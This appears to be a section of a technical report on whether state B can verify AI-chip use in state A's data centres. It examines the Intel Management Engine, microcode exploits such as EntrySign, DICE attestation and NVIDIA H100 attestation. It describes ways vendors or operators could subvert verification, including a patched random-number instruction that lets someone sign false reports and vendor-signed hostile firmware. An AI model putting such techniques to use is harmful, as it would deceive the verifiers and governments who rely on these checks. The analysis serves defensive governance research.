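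Intel answered in *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025) that the researchers had physical access to the machines and relied on flaws reported between 2017 and 2021, which it had already mitigated. It said a computer with current firmware is safe if its manufacturer also completed the final production steps Intel recommends. The two positions are compatible, because the weakness can remain in the chip while updates close the known ways to reach it. However, the owner then depends on the manufacturer to have completed those steps and on Intel for further updates. Intel's list of potentially affected products also includes some server chipsets.

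On 31 March 2026 a researcher affiliated with Positive Technologies said he had extracted another shared key from a Gemini Lake computer. Intel (2026) replied that the problem affected only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, and that Trust Domain Extensions, a newer Intel technology for isolating virtual machines, was safe. None of this work shows that anyone has extracted the keys of a current Intel server.

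The 2025 article also makes the most specific accusation about Intel's own access, which concerns a debugging module that the engine's ROM will load if it finds a signed copy in the computer's flash memory. While this module runs, the ROM leaves the root keys accessible to it. Positive Technologies calls the module "a real backdoor" because Intel's engineers could use it to decrypt data that the built-in TPM protects, perhaps remotely by sending the module as a firmware update.

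The accusation goes further than the evidence. The researchers admit that they have never seen the module, and they say Intel leaves it out of the firmware it gives to computer makers. Gehler and colleagues mention it openly in Intel's white paper, though as a debugging aid. This latent capability is troubling for B because Intel would need only its own signature to use it.

### Is the engine a backdoor?

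Part of the quarrel is about the word. The author of TechRepublic's *Is the Intel Management Engine a backdoor?* answers yes, using a definition that covers any method, often secret, of bypassing normal authentication. A contributor to the coreboot mailing list (2018) rejected the label because Intel documents the features people complain about. If the word covers only deliberate, undisclosed access, the accusation needs five premises:

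1. **The owner can neither read nor replace the engine's code.** The second half is true. The first is too strong, although EFF said that secrecy made an audit impossible. Positive Technologies worked out how Intel had compressed the code and then read it. Skochinsky and Corna even prefer auditing the compiled program, since that is what the hardware runs, but they concede that it takes a lot of time.
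2. **The code has enough power to spy on the computer or control it.** This is largely true. VT-d can restrict access to memory, but SA-00086 and the boot ROM flaw showed how much an attacker gains by controlling the engine.
3. **The owner cannot turn it off.** No supported method exists for ordinary customers, and the unofficial ones leave the start-up code running.
4. **Someone can use this power without the owner's permission.** Attackers could do so through the AMT flaw. For Intel itself the evidence is weaker. Gehler and colleagues say that computer makers deliver the updates, and that software on the main processor installs them, so the owner normally has a chance to refuse.
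5. **Intel or a government created that access on purpose and hid it.** No public evidence shows this. The known flaws look like ordinary mistakes, and nobody has published a version of the engine's firmware that contains a deliberate covert entrance.

The first three premises describe a latent capability, and they are enough to give critics a good case. Intel asks its customers to accept secret, highly privileged code and offers them no way to turn it off. Yet it built an off switch for manufacturers whose customer was evaluating a US government programme, and everyone else learned of it from researchers in Moscow. *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode* (Shuster, 2017) quotes a message in which Pearson wrote that the NSA had basically admitted the engine "can't be trusted". The suspicion has lasted, and in 2024 a Chinese industry association called for an official review of Intel's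 products.

Skochinsky and Corna draw the opposite conclusion from the same switch, asking why the US government would need such a switch if it already controlled Intel. The question is fair but not decisive, because an agency with a secret way into the engine would still want to close it on its own computers. The switch is therefore poor evidence for or against a backdoor. It is better evidence that someone buying for the US government considered the engine a risk, and that Intel did not tell its other customers how to reduce that risk.

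Intel can point out that the engine serves real purposes. Companies need to repair computers remotely, something has to start the hardware, and keys are safer on a processor that malware in the main operating system cannot easily reach. Skochinsky and Corna, who have no special relationship with Intel, think it was logical to give these jobs to an existing processor, and consider the story of an NSA backdoor "pretty unlikely". Positive Technologies, despite its criticism, calls the security architecture highly reliable.

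Intel has also denied the charge outright. In a statement quoted by TechRepublic, Steve Grobman, an Intel chief technology officer, wrote that "Intel does not put back doors in its products" and that the products do not give Intel access to a computer without the user's explicit permission. Nothing in the public record contradicts him. But his statement is about what Intel builds and what access it has. B also needs to know what Intel would do if its government ordered it to sign something new.

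## Microcode updates and what they can change inside a processor

The management engine works alongside a computer's main processor. Intel and AMD can also change the main processor itself by updating its microcode, the low-level code that defines how some instructions behave. An instruction is a single operation, such as adding two numbers, and every program is a list of instructions. Inspectors can read a compiled program to see which instructions it contains, but they have to assume that the processor carries out each one as its manual describes. A microcode update can make that assumption false without changing the program.

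### Why processors need patches

*Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues, 2019) explains how microcode works in older AMD processors. Circuits handle the common instructions directly. For rarer or more complicated ones, such as division, the processor looks up a series of smaller steps, called microcode, in a read-only memory (ROM) on the chip.

Mistakes in a processor are expensive to correct after it has been sold. In 1994 Intel's Pentium turned out to give wrong answers to some divisions, and Koppe and colleagues say the episode showed a clear economic need for a way to repair chips in the field. They add that modern designs have millions of lines of code and that nobody has worked out how to verify one completely. Intel has been able to patch microcode since 1995 and AMD since 1999. Manufacturers now also use patches to close security holes and sometimes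 to add features.

Nobody can rewrite the ROM, so a patch goes into a small writable memory beside it. The processor also keeps a short list of places in the ROM where it should switch to the patch. On the AMD chips, this list had eight entries. When an instruction reaches one of those places, the processor runs the patch, which can then return to the original microcode or finish the instruction itself.

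Because of this design, a patch cannot alter the circuits. Koppe and colleagues could change only the microcoded instructions, and they were unsure whether a patch could affect the instructions that circuits handle. Their changes applied to every program on the machine, not just a chosen one. Newer processors may have different limits.

### Loading a patch at every start

The writable memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the computer has to reload the patch each time it starts. Intel's *Microcode Update Guidance* describes several points at which this can happen. Intel prefers the earliest, when the processor loads a patch from the BIOS storage chip before running the first BIOS instruction. The BIOS can also load a patch a little later, and the operating system can load one as it starts or while the computer is running. *The Linux Microcode Loader*, part of the Linux kernel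 documentation, notes that loading from the operating system works even after the manufacturer has stopped supporting a machine, which makes it useful for old computers.

A restart generally clears a microcode update, but Intel lists exceptions. Some parts of an update take effect only after a restart, and changes an update makes to certain records persist.

In the two-state case, a processor under the inspectors' microscope would therefore contain no patch, so they would have to look in the BIOS storage and on the operating system's disk. Even then, someone could load a different patch for an hour, restart the machine and leave little or no evidence in the processor.

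State B has some control here, because its own BIOS or operating system loads the patch and B can refuse a new one. B can also compare its copy with the one Intel publishes for everyone on GitHub. According to Intel's *Loading Microcode from the OS* (2020), the processor accepts a patch that matches its model and platform. Intel does not mention matching by serial number, so a patch for one data centre may be harder to hide than OpenTitan firmware signed for a single device. However, Intel's updates are generally cumulative, so if B refuses one change, it usually has to go without every later fix as well.

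### What the Bochum group did with older AMD chips

Koppe and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany first published their study of how AMD's secret microcode worked, and what someone could do with it, in 2017. They tested three processors from AMD's K8 and K10 generations, sold between 2004 and 2013, which did not check patches for a cryptographic signature. They learned enough of the code to write their own patches by observing how altered patches changed the chips' behaviour and by photographing the ROM of one chip. However, their software could interpret only about 40 per cent of the instructions in AMD's existing patches.

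One of their patches counted how often a program used division. Another made the processor run hidden code when a program divided two particular numbers, and otherwise left division working normally. A web page opened in Firefox could supply those numbers. They also designed changes to a bit-shifting instruction that would make an encryption program produce occasional errors or take slightly longer, depending on its secret key. An attacker could use either effect to work out the key, even though the encryption program had no flaw.

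A trigger like the one in the division patch also weakens B's comparison with the public copy. Millions of computers could run the same patch without any visible fault if nobody but its author knew the values that activated it.

AMD could not add a signature check to these old chips, and Koppe and colleagues do not report a fix for them. AMD had introduced strong cryptographic protection for newer processors in 2011, and Intel had been signing its updates since 1995. The study therefore shows how much a patch can change inside a processor, but not that an outsider could install one on a current server.

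### Intel's decryption key

Intel signs and encrypts its updates, so outsiders who download a patch from GitHub cannot read it. But in 2020 Maxim Goryachy, Mark Ermolov and Dmitry Sklyarov extracted the key that decrypts updates for Celeron, Pentium and Atom chips based on Intel's Goldmont design, according to Packet Storm's *Researchers Extract Secret Key Used To Encrypt Intel CPU Code*. They had used an earlier flaw to enter a service mode that Intel's engineers use for debugging.

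TechRadar's *Intel may have just shed its most intimate CPU secrets* says that the researchers did not find the separate key that Intel uses to sign updates. Chips do not contain that key, so taking one apart would not reveal it. The researchers could now study Intel's updates and run their own microcode on an unlocked chip, but their changes would not survive a restart. They could not produce an update that an ordinary Intel computer would accept.

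Intel had patched the flaw that led to the service mode, but Techzine notes that someone could still return a chip to older, unpatched firmware. It says the main risk involves physical access. B's operators have physical access to their own machines, but Goldmont is a design for low-power chips, not the processors in AI servers.

### EntrySign

Google's security team found a flaw in the signature check that AMD uses to keep other people's microcode out of its processors. The team could make four generations of processors, Zen 1 to Zen 4, accept any microcode it wrote. The flaw, called EntrySign, affects both server and PC processors, and AMD added Zen 5 to its list of affected products in April 2025. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces Google's advisory.

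The mistake was in how AMD hashed the patch before checking the signature. AMD used a function that lets anyone with its key make two different patches with the same hash, and every processor had to contain that key. Once Google's researchers obtained the key, they could make their own patch match a signature that AMD had issued for a different patch.

Google reported the problem in September 2024. AMD sent a fix to its customers in December, and the two companies announced the flaw in February 2025. Solar Designer reported a month later that the fix replaces the weak function with a secure one. The fix also updates the AMD Secure Processor, another component that AMD controls and the counterpart of Intel's management engine, so that the new check is in place before the main processor can try to load a patch.

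The repair has been slow to reach some machines. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) reported in April that updating the operating system was not enough and that a complete fix still needed a BIOS update from the computer's manufacturer. Linux developers also added a check that loads only AMD patches whose hashes are on a list. This makes it harder to install an altered patch through Linux, but an administrator can still install one by changing the operating system first.

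According to TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*, AMD stressed that an attacker would need administrator rights on the machine. That requirement helps against outsiders, but B's operators are the administrators of B's servers. On an unpatched server, they could change how the processor behaves without AMD's help and use this to deceive the verifier. Google Cloud said in February 2025 that it knew of no attacks using the flaw.

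### One altered instruction

To prove its finding, Google published a patch that made RDRAND, an instruction that programs use to obtain random numbers, always return the number 4. Google made the demonstration harmless by having the instruction also mark its result as invalid, so a correctly written program would reject the 4. A hostile patch could mark the result as valid.

Suppose a treaty device in a data centre signs reports about how the chips there are being used. During its initial setup, the device's software creates a 256-bit secret key from four 64-bit random numbers generated by RDRAND. If RDRAND works properly, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, far too many to try. But if a patch makes it always return 4, there is only one possible key, and anyone who knows about the patch can work it out.

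An attacker would probably choose something less obvious. The altered instruction could return numbers that look random but depend entirely on a hidden 32-bit value, leaving only 2³² possible keys, or about 4.3 billion. The attacker could compute the public key for each until one matches the device's published key. At 100,000 attempts a second, checking them all would take about 12 hours.

The software on the device would be identical to the software both states inspected, and its hash would match. The key would work normally, and its signatures would pass every check. But whoever had written the patch could sign false reports in the device's name. State A could make B appear to have broken the agreement if the device were in B's data centre, or report compliance that never happened if it were in A's.

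The patch would also be needed only while the device created its key. After a restart with the ordinary microcode, the instruction would work properly again, but the key would still be weak.

Many systems mix random numbers from several sources, so one bad instruction need not determine the key. This defends well against the simple version of the attack, but less well against a vendor that can also alter other instructions, because the mixing happens on the same processor. The Bochum group's altered shift instruction could expose a secret key without changing the random numbers.

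Random-number instructions can also fail by accident. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported in October 2025 that two versions of RDSEED, a related instruction, could silently fail on AMD's Zen 5 processors under certain loads. The Linux kernel used a third version, which worked correctly, but programs that relied on either faulty version could have produced weak keys.

### The microcode version in a signed report

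Confidential computing lets a customer run a program on someone else's server while the processor hides the program's data from the server's owner. heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability* says that, in theory, the customer then has to trust only the processor's manufacturer. The processor signs a report that the customer can check, and on AMD's SEV-SNP system this report includes version numbers. *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft standard for describing these reports, says that a single 64-bit number holds the security patch levels, with one byte for each component.

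After EntrySign, Google Cloud told customers who wanted to confirm the repair to look for a microcode version of at least 219. In hexadecimal, 219 is DB, which matches the last two digits of the corrected revision for AMD's Milan processors, 0x0A0011DB. A verifier could use the same check to see whether B had installed the repair, which is useful given what B's operators could do without it.

But the number identifies the repair only because AMD says that version 219 contains it. The number is a single byte with only 256 possible values, so it cannot identify the patch's contents as a full hash can. If AMD signed a second patch with different behaviour and also numbered it 219, this part of the attestation report would look the same. AMD could also put a hostile change in version 220, and a verifier that required version 219 or later would accept it. Attestation has the same problem with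 other vendor-signed firmware.

### Trade secrets and attackers

Manufacturers have reasonable arguments for keeping microcode secret. It contains details of how the processor works that competitors would like to know. A readable patch may also help attackers find the vulnerability it fixes and exploit it on computers that have not yet installed the patch. Packet Storm mentions this danger in its report on the Intel key.

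The signature, not the encryption, determines who can install a patch. In the Goldmont case, researchers could decrypt Intel's updates but still could not sign one. For B, encryption mainly means that its engineers cannot read the updates they are asked to load. Koppe and colleagues complained that neither experts nor users could examine the updates for accidental or deliberate mistakes. In January 2025 Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers who had found EntrySign, wrote that he had only just been allowed to see AMD's patch for it, after a computer maker released it early.

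A manufacturer can also show code to inspectors without publishing it. *Securing the unseen vulnerability research in confidential computing* describes reviews in which Google used design documents and source code to examine AMD's and Intel's confidential-computing systems. The reviews confirmed more than 30 problems. AMD later published the source code of one of these components, its SEV-SNP firmware for Genoa processors, in August 2023, according to *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024). Neither example involved giving a foreign government access to all of a processor's microcode, which would be a much larger concession.

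B's inspectors would also need a specification, or a system on which to run the patches, as well as the decryption key. The Bochum group's *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020) warns that even a readable patch is hard to understand without one of these. So although protecting trade secrets is a fair reason not to publish everything, it is a weak reason to refuse a confidential inspection with the necessary documents.

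## What attestation proves, and why it accepts firmware the vendor has signed

Many devices include a full hash of their firmware in their attestation reports. Unlike AMD's one-byte version numbers, a full hash identifies one exact file. But the vendor usually supplies the list of hashes the checker accepts. If the vendor signs a hostile version and adds its hash to the list, the check succeeds.

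In attestation, a device gives a signed report containing measurements, which are hashes of firmware or configuration that it records as it starts. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, complains that policy proposals refer to "cryptographic attestation" without addressing whether anyone can build it or which attackers it would have to withstand. The attacker matters because attestation works well against an outsider but much less well against the vendor.

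### From a device secret to a signed report

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a standard way to build attestation into chips that have no TPM. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) describes the first steps. The manufacturer gives each chip its own random secret, the Unique Device Secret (*UDS*). When the chip starts, only the engine can read this secret. The engine hashes the first piece of firmware, *F*₁, and mixes the hash with the secret:

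*CDI*₁ = HMAC(*UDS*, Hash(*F*₁))

HMAC hashes a message together with a secret key, and nobody can feasibly recover the key from the result. Here the result is the Compound Device Identifier (*CDI*), which is also secret. The engine then blocks access to *UDS*, erases any traces of it from memory and passes *CDI*₁ to *F*₁. If malware replaces *F*₁, the malware receives a different value and cannot obtain the original one.

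The keys can be no stronger than the device secret, so a predictable secret would be as damaging as the sabotaged random-number instruction in the earlier example. The standard also requires the chip to withhold the secret while a debug mode is on. Intel's management engine instead makes its root keys available when it runs Intel's debugging module.

Google's *Open Profile for DICE* explains how to turn these values into signing keys. The engine derives one key pair from *UDS* and another from *CDI*₁. It uses the first pair to sign a certificate for the second, and this certificate contains the measurement of *F*₁. It then destroys the private half of the first pair. Next, *F*₁ does the same for the firmware that follows it, using *CDI*₁ in place of *UDS*. In simplified form:

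*CDI*₂ = HMAC(*CDI*₁, Hash(*F*₂))

Google's version also mixes in the chip's configuration, the key that authorises the code, and whether the chip is in debug mode. The process can repeat for every layer in the device, with each layer signing a certificate for the next. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft for public comment, trust in any layer depends on every layer before it.

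Trust in the first certificate in the chain has to come from outside the device. Usually the vendor signs the certificate to vouch for the public key that matches the device secret. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* also allows the device to sign its own certificate, in which case the checker looks up the key in a trusted register of devices.

To request a report, the checker sends a random number it has not used before, called a challenge. The device signs the challenge together with its measurements and returns the signature and certificates. Without a challenge, an operator could save a good report, change the firmware and keep sending the old one.

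In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a general framework from the internet's main standards body, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues note that the challenge proves the device signed the report recently, but not that it took the measurements recently. The device may have taken them much earlier, when it last started, so an attacker who breaks into running firmware may leave them unchanged. The draft DICE architecture includes a flag for code that the device does not measure again after loading it.

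### The check as a formula

Let *pk* be the device's public key, *c* the challenge, *m* the measurements and *s* the signature. *R* is the set of reference values, which are the measurements the checker expects from approved firmware. The checker accepts the report if:

Chain(*pk*) is valid **and** Verify(*pk*, (*c*, *m*), *s*) is valid **and** *m* ∈ *R*

The first term requires an unbroken chain of certificates from the vendor's root key to *pk*. The second requires the device's signature to be valid for both the challenge and the measurements. The third requires the measurements to be on the approved list. An AI server contains many components with their own firmware, so the checker has to repeat these checks for each one.

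The vendor is involved in all three terms. Birkholz and colleagues say that the party vouching for the device and the party supplying the reference values are each typically a manufacturer. The vendor also designed the chip that takes the measurements and holds the signing key. Some vendors, including NVIDIA, also offer to run the check, in which case the customer receives only the vendor's verdict.

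The vendor adds a hash to the approved list with each release, and the draft DICE architecture also provides for revocation lists, which checkers use to reject particular measurements. The approved list can also be looser than a set of hashes. The draft allows a checker to look up firmware by its vendor, model and version, and Birkholz and colleagues mention accepting any value within a range. With a rule such as "version 5 or later", the vendor would not need to add an entry for each new release.

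### Four ways to change the firmware

For example, a data centre in state A might run the vendor's chips, with A as the prover and state B as the verifier. B's computer sends the challenges and checks the reports against reference values from the vendor.

| Case | Chain(*pk*) | Verify(*pk*, (*c*, *m*), *s*) | *m* ∈ *R* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) An outsider alters the firmware | Valid | Valid | **Fails** | Rejected |
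| (b) The vendor signs a new version and adds its hash to *R* | Valid | Valid | True | Accepted |
| (c) A lower layer that the vendor controls reports the old hash while new code runs | Valid | Valid | True | Accepted |
| (d) The vendor certifies a key held by an imitation device | Valid | Valid | True | Accepted |

In case (a), secure boot should stop the altered firmware from running. If it does run, the untouched layer below measures it and records a hash that is not in *R*. The outsider could edit the report to show the old hash, but that would invalidate the signature. Attestation was designed to catch this attack, and does so reliably unless the outsider breaks in after the measurement.

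In case (b), the vendor follows exactly the steps it would follow for a security patch. As with secure boot, none of the terms depends on what the new code does.

The Trusted Computing Group's standard allows two kinds of Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE). One is fixed by the end of manufacturing, and the other can be updated by the manufacturer. The standard permits the second kind because complex products, such as CPUs and baseboard management controllers, may need updates. Nothing measures the engine itself, so an update to it does not appear in the attestation report. The standard says that such an update should not change the Compound Device Identifier (*CDI*), and that customers have to trust the update process.

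Suppose the vendor installs an engine that runs a new program, *F*₁′, but still puts Hash(*F*₁) into the formula. The result is HMAC(*UDS*, Hash(*F*₁)), as before, so the chip derives the same keys and reports the same measurements. B's computer cannot distinguish it from the chip that the inspectors approved.

It is harder for the vendor to do this from a higher layer. If the vendor changes *F*₁ to report a false hash for *F*₂, the engine measures the changed *F*₁, and its new hash also has to be in *R*. So if the engine is fixed and B controls the list, case (c) should be impossible unless the chip differs from its published design or has a flaw at the lowest level, like the one in the boot ROM of Intel's management engine.

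In **case (d)**, the vendor signs a certificate for a key that is not inside one of its chips. An ordinary program on a server could hold the key and answer every challenge with the measurements B expects, while the real accelerator runs something else. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker might get someone to endorse a key that the attacker controls. They have a manufacturing failure in mind, but a vendor could do this deliberately without tricking anyone into signing, because it signs the certificates itself.

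How easy this is depends on how the vendor sets up its devices. Google's profile describes three methods:

- The manufacturer generates the secret and its certificate outside the chip, copies them in and destroys its own copy of the secret.
- The chip combines a random number of its own with one from the factory. The factory then reads out the public key and certifies it.
- The chip makes its secret in the same way, but the manufacturer keeps only a list of hashes of public keys. A certificate authority later certifies any key that the manufacturer approves, without asking for proof that the device holds the private half.

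The third method makes an imitation especially easy, since the manufacturer only has to add one more hash to its list. With the first method, B cannot confirm that the manufacturer destroyed its copy of the secret. A manufacturer that kept it could calculate HMAC(*UDS*, Hash(*F*₁)), as the hash of the firmware is not secret, and then sign any report in the name of a real chip. The second method is the safest of the three, provided that the chip's own random number is truly random and never leaves the chip.

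In 2025 researchers also broke confidential computing using physical access to servers. This is a different weakness, because the attacks did not need the vendor's cooperation.

### Authenticity, identity and honesty

People who say that a device has "passed attestation" may mean that the vendor made the device and its firmware (authenticity), that both are the same as before (identity), or that the firmware does what the vendor claims (honesty).

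Strictly speaking, attestation shows only that the vendor has vouched for something as authentic, and in case (d) the vendor has vouched for a program that imitates a chip.

Attestation sometimes identifies the exact firmware. In DICE, any change to the measured firmware also changes the keys. A draft from the Open Compute Project describes how a customer who rents a server can use this by issuing its own certificate for a key that depends on the first firmware layer. If anyone changes that layer, the device can no longer produce the key, and the certificate stops working until the old firmware is restored. B could use such a certificate to notice a change without a list from the vendor, but case (c) would defeat it.

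Some designs deliberately treat two firmware versions as the same if the same party authorised both. Google's profile has an optional second secret for encrypting stored data. This secret depends on the key that authorises the firmware but not on the code, so that a device can still read its data after an update. However, a hostile update authorised with the same vendor key could also decrypt what the inspected version had stored.

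Attestation can show that the chip started with exactly the firmware file that inspectors read, which is valuable. But it can't show that the file is safe, so any confidence in that has to come from the inspectors' review. If they missed a planted flaw, a successful check confirms that the chip started with the flawed file.

Trustworthy firmware would also solve only part of B's problem, since B ultimately wants to know which models and programs the chips are running. Baker and colleagues list finding this out as an open research problem, even for chips whose system software the verifier can check. They say security features built into AI chips could give a verifier the clearest view of how the chips are used, but they count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges.

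The Trusted Computing Group, which writes the standards, says that some trust has to come from outside the automated process, for example from design reviews, manufacturing audits and physical security. An ordinary customer can leave most of this to the vendor, but B would have to send its own people into the vendor's design offices and factories, which is much more intrusive than collecting signed reports.

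### What B could check for itself

B could hash the firmware that its inspectors read and put only those hashes in *R*, instead of using the vendor's list. Nothing in the standards prevents this, and *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, a listing of proposed standards, mentions distributors and device owners as possible sources of reference values. B would need to know exactly how the device calculates its hashes, because the results match only if both use the same method.

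This is a good answer to case (b). The vendor can still sign a new version, but B's computer will reject it until B has examined it. B's computer will also reject every genuine patch until then, so A has to leave known flaws unpatched while B's engineers work.

The same policy creates another risk in B's own data centre. If B stays on the approved version and sends reports to A, A can learn from them which known flaws B has not fixed. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows a device is running weak firmware can target attacks better.

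B's own list doesn't protect against case (d), because an imitation can report an approved hash. To prevent this, B also has to record the device keys. Its inspectors could connect directly to each chip during inspection, record its public key and reject any other key from then on. The Open Compute Project's draft develops this into a system in which a data-centre operator issues its own certificate for each device on arrival. The operator has to trust the vendor's certificates only at that moment. A device can hold certificates from several parties at once, so both states could issue one on inspection day.

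Recording the key would not help if the vendor had kept a copy of the device secret. The Open Compute Project suggests using a key that also depends on a second random number, which the owner writes into the chip's fuses on delivery. This protects the owner from the vendor. But A owns the chips in its own data centre, and A and the vendor together might know both numbers, so B's inspectors would probably have to write the second number themselves.

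Inspectors could also attach a reader to the flash memory, the chip that stores the firmware, and compare its contents with the version they had approved. They should not rely on a copy that the device provides, because the firmware they are checking would produce that copy.

This can catch case (c) because the new code has to be stored somewhere. Neither of the other checks can catch it. However, a reading would miss code held in memory inside the processor, which it cannot reach, or code that the operating system loads later, as happens with microcode. A reading also shows only what was stored at one moment, and someone could replace the file the next day. B can take readings in A's data centre only when A lets B's inspectors in.

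Finally, B could demand reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the published source code into exactly the same binary. B's engineers could read the source, compile it themselves and add the resulting hash to *R*. This is the best of the three answers to case (b) because it helps B decide whether to approve an update, not just learn that one exists. It would also have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, which existed only in the binary. But it would not reveal a flaw that the vendor hid in the source and B's engineers missed.

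| B's check | (a) Outsider's change | (b) New vendor version | (c) False hash from below | (d) Imitation device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reference values | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it, unless B also recorded the device keys |
| Reading the flash memory | Catches it if the code is stored there | Catches it if the code is stored there | Catches it if the code is stored there | Misses the false key, but may find altered code on the real chip |
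| Reproducible builds | Catches it when B compares hashes | Catches code that is not in the source, and sabotage that reviewers notice | Misses it | Misses it |

B would do best to combine these checks. Its own reference values, a record of the device keys and a fixed engine would together cover all four cases, as long as the vendor has no copy of the device secrets and the hardware matches its design. The second condition is hard to check. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip layout with its design code among the problems that still need research.

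### Can the other party tell?

The argument's fifth premise, that the other party cannot tell when the firmware has changed for the worse, is true for attestation as vendors normally provide it. The vendor supplies both the certificates and the reference values, and the check accepts three of the four cases.

If a chip has a fixed engine and the verifier keeps its own list of hashes and keys, the premise is largely false about the change itself, because B would learn that A's chips were running different firmware as soon as it checked a report made after the next restart. The premise remains true if the vendor can update the chip's lowest layer without leaving a trace, or knows the device secret. B therefore needs to find out which kind of chip A is using before it relies on any report.

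Even on the better kind of chip, B learns only that the firmware has changed, not whether the change is harmful. Ansari argues that hardware for AI agreements should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, but need not prevent it. Attestation with B's own reference values could meet that standard. But a new firmware hash, unlike a broken seal at a nuclear site, is not suspicious in itself. It usually results from an ordinary security patch, so B would still have to examine every update to find a harmful one.

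## NVIDIA's signed GPU firmware and its attestation services

NVIDIA fills almost every role in the attestation of its data-centre GPUs. It certifies the device keys, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs a cloud service that can check attestation reports for customers. Its recent GPU generations are Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the newest. NVIDIA has published little about how these chips' security components work together, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues studied the H100 from the outside in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025).

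### Three processors that run NVIDIA's code

A GPU contains small processors that start and manage the chip while the rest of it does the calculations. Three of them matter most here. The last column of the table is an inference from each processor's job, and nobody has reported firmware of the kind it describes.

| Processor | What it does | What altered firmware on it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the firmware that follows | Let unapproved firmware start |
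| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Initialises the GPU, manages its resources and agrees encryption keys with the driver | Refuse work, or give the driver false information |
| SEC2, a security processor | Sets up protected memory, decrypts incoming data and, according to NVIDIA's patents, produces attestation reports | Report false measurements, or expose the data |

The Linux kernel document *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how Hopper and Blackwell GPUs start. The FSP runs from its boot ROM at power-on. Later the driver, running on the main processor, sends the FSP the location of a firmware file called FMC, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the FSP starts the FMC, which then checks and loads GSP-RM, the GSP's main program. Because the driver supplies the public key, the FSP presumably compares it with a value stored in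 the chip, as secure boot normally requires.

NVIDIA signs both files, according to Gu and colleagues. On some boards a separate Microchip controller also checks the FSP's firmware, but neither account of the start-up includes a signature from the owner. On the public evidence, NVIDIA's signature is enough, so the argument's first premise holds for these GPUs. The second premise seems equally well supported. The Linux kernel document *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* says that on Ampere, the generation before Hopper, signed code at the highest privilege level can reach almost everything on the chip. The developers expect later designs to be mostly similar.

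The FMC and GSP-RM files usually come with the driver, so a driver update can also update the firmware. B's inspectors could therefore miss the GSP's program if they copied only the flash memory on the GPU board. As with microcode, though, B's operators choose what to load and can compare it with other customers' copies.

Software can also change how a GPU operates without new firmware. Through the FSP, it can read and change settings called "knobs", including those for error correction, the links between GPUs and confidential-computing mode. The GPU can store a new value and apply it at later startups, so inspectors who approved the firmware would have to record the settings too.

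### What the open-source driver leaves closed

NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver and of nvTrust, its attestation tools. The GPU firmware remains closed, as does the part of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, that connects ordinary programs to the GPU. To work around this, Gu and colleagues added monitoring code to the open driver, recorded its exchanges with the GPU and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

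Gu and colleagues still could not settle some basic questions, including which processor performs attestation. NVIDIA's speakers said in a 2023 conference talk that the FSP does, but in the patents it is SEC2. Gu and colleagues think the difference does not affect security, because the customer has to trust both processors anyway. That is reasonable for an ordinary customer, but B's inspectors would need to know which processor's firmware to read.

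The researchers also scanned the 16-megabyte region through which a server can reach the H100's control registers, making about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94 per cent of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error code. In confidential-computing mode, the share fell to 0.02 per cent, or 1,042 reads. NVIDIA has not published what the registers that still return values do, and Gu and colleagues called on it to explain them.

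Watching these exchanges revealed a flaw. The driver and the GSP encrypt the contents of their commands but leave most of the accompanying information readable. Someone who controls the server could change some of that information and might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. The group reported its findings to NVIDIA. In the two-state case, this flaw helps the prover, who controls the server. Watching the exchanges would not expose a hidden function in GSP-RM that responds only to a command the driver does not normally send.

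### One attestation, step by step

Suppose that B wants to check a GPU in A's data centre. The GPU works with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the main processor encrypts. On Blackwell, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the encryption also covers the link between the main processor and the GPU and the links between GPUs. The main processor and the GPU each produce a report. Gu and colleagues traced the GPU's part on an H100:

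1. **Certificates.** The verifier, a program inside the virtual machine, collects two certificates from the GPU and three from the driver. They connect the GPU's attestation key to NVIDIA's root key. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver.
2. **Certificate status.** The verifier asks NVIDIA's online status service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
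3. **Report.** The GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records and the identifiers of its driver and VBIOS, the start-up firmware on the GPU board.
4. **Reference values.** The verifier uses those identifiers to download the matching reference files from NVIDIA. It checks NVIDIA's signature on the files and then compares the measurements.
5. **Result.** If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

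Customers can also send the report to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which does the comparison for them and returns a signed verdict.

| Part of the check | What NVIDIA could do alone | What a local verifier removes | What a user loses without the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device certificates | Certify a key held outside a real GPU | Nothing | Nothing, because the GPU and driver supply them |
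| Certificate status | Revoke a good certificate, or leave a bad one valid | Nothing | Current information about revocations |
| GPU report | Sign firmware that produces a false report | Nothing | Nothing, because the GPU produces it |
| Reference values | Approve a new version, or withdraw an old one | Nothing, unless the user keeps a separate list | Values for later releases |
| NRAS verdict | Pass or fail a GPU whatever its report contains | The need for NVIDIA's verdict | The verdict |

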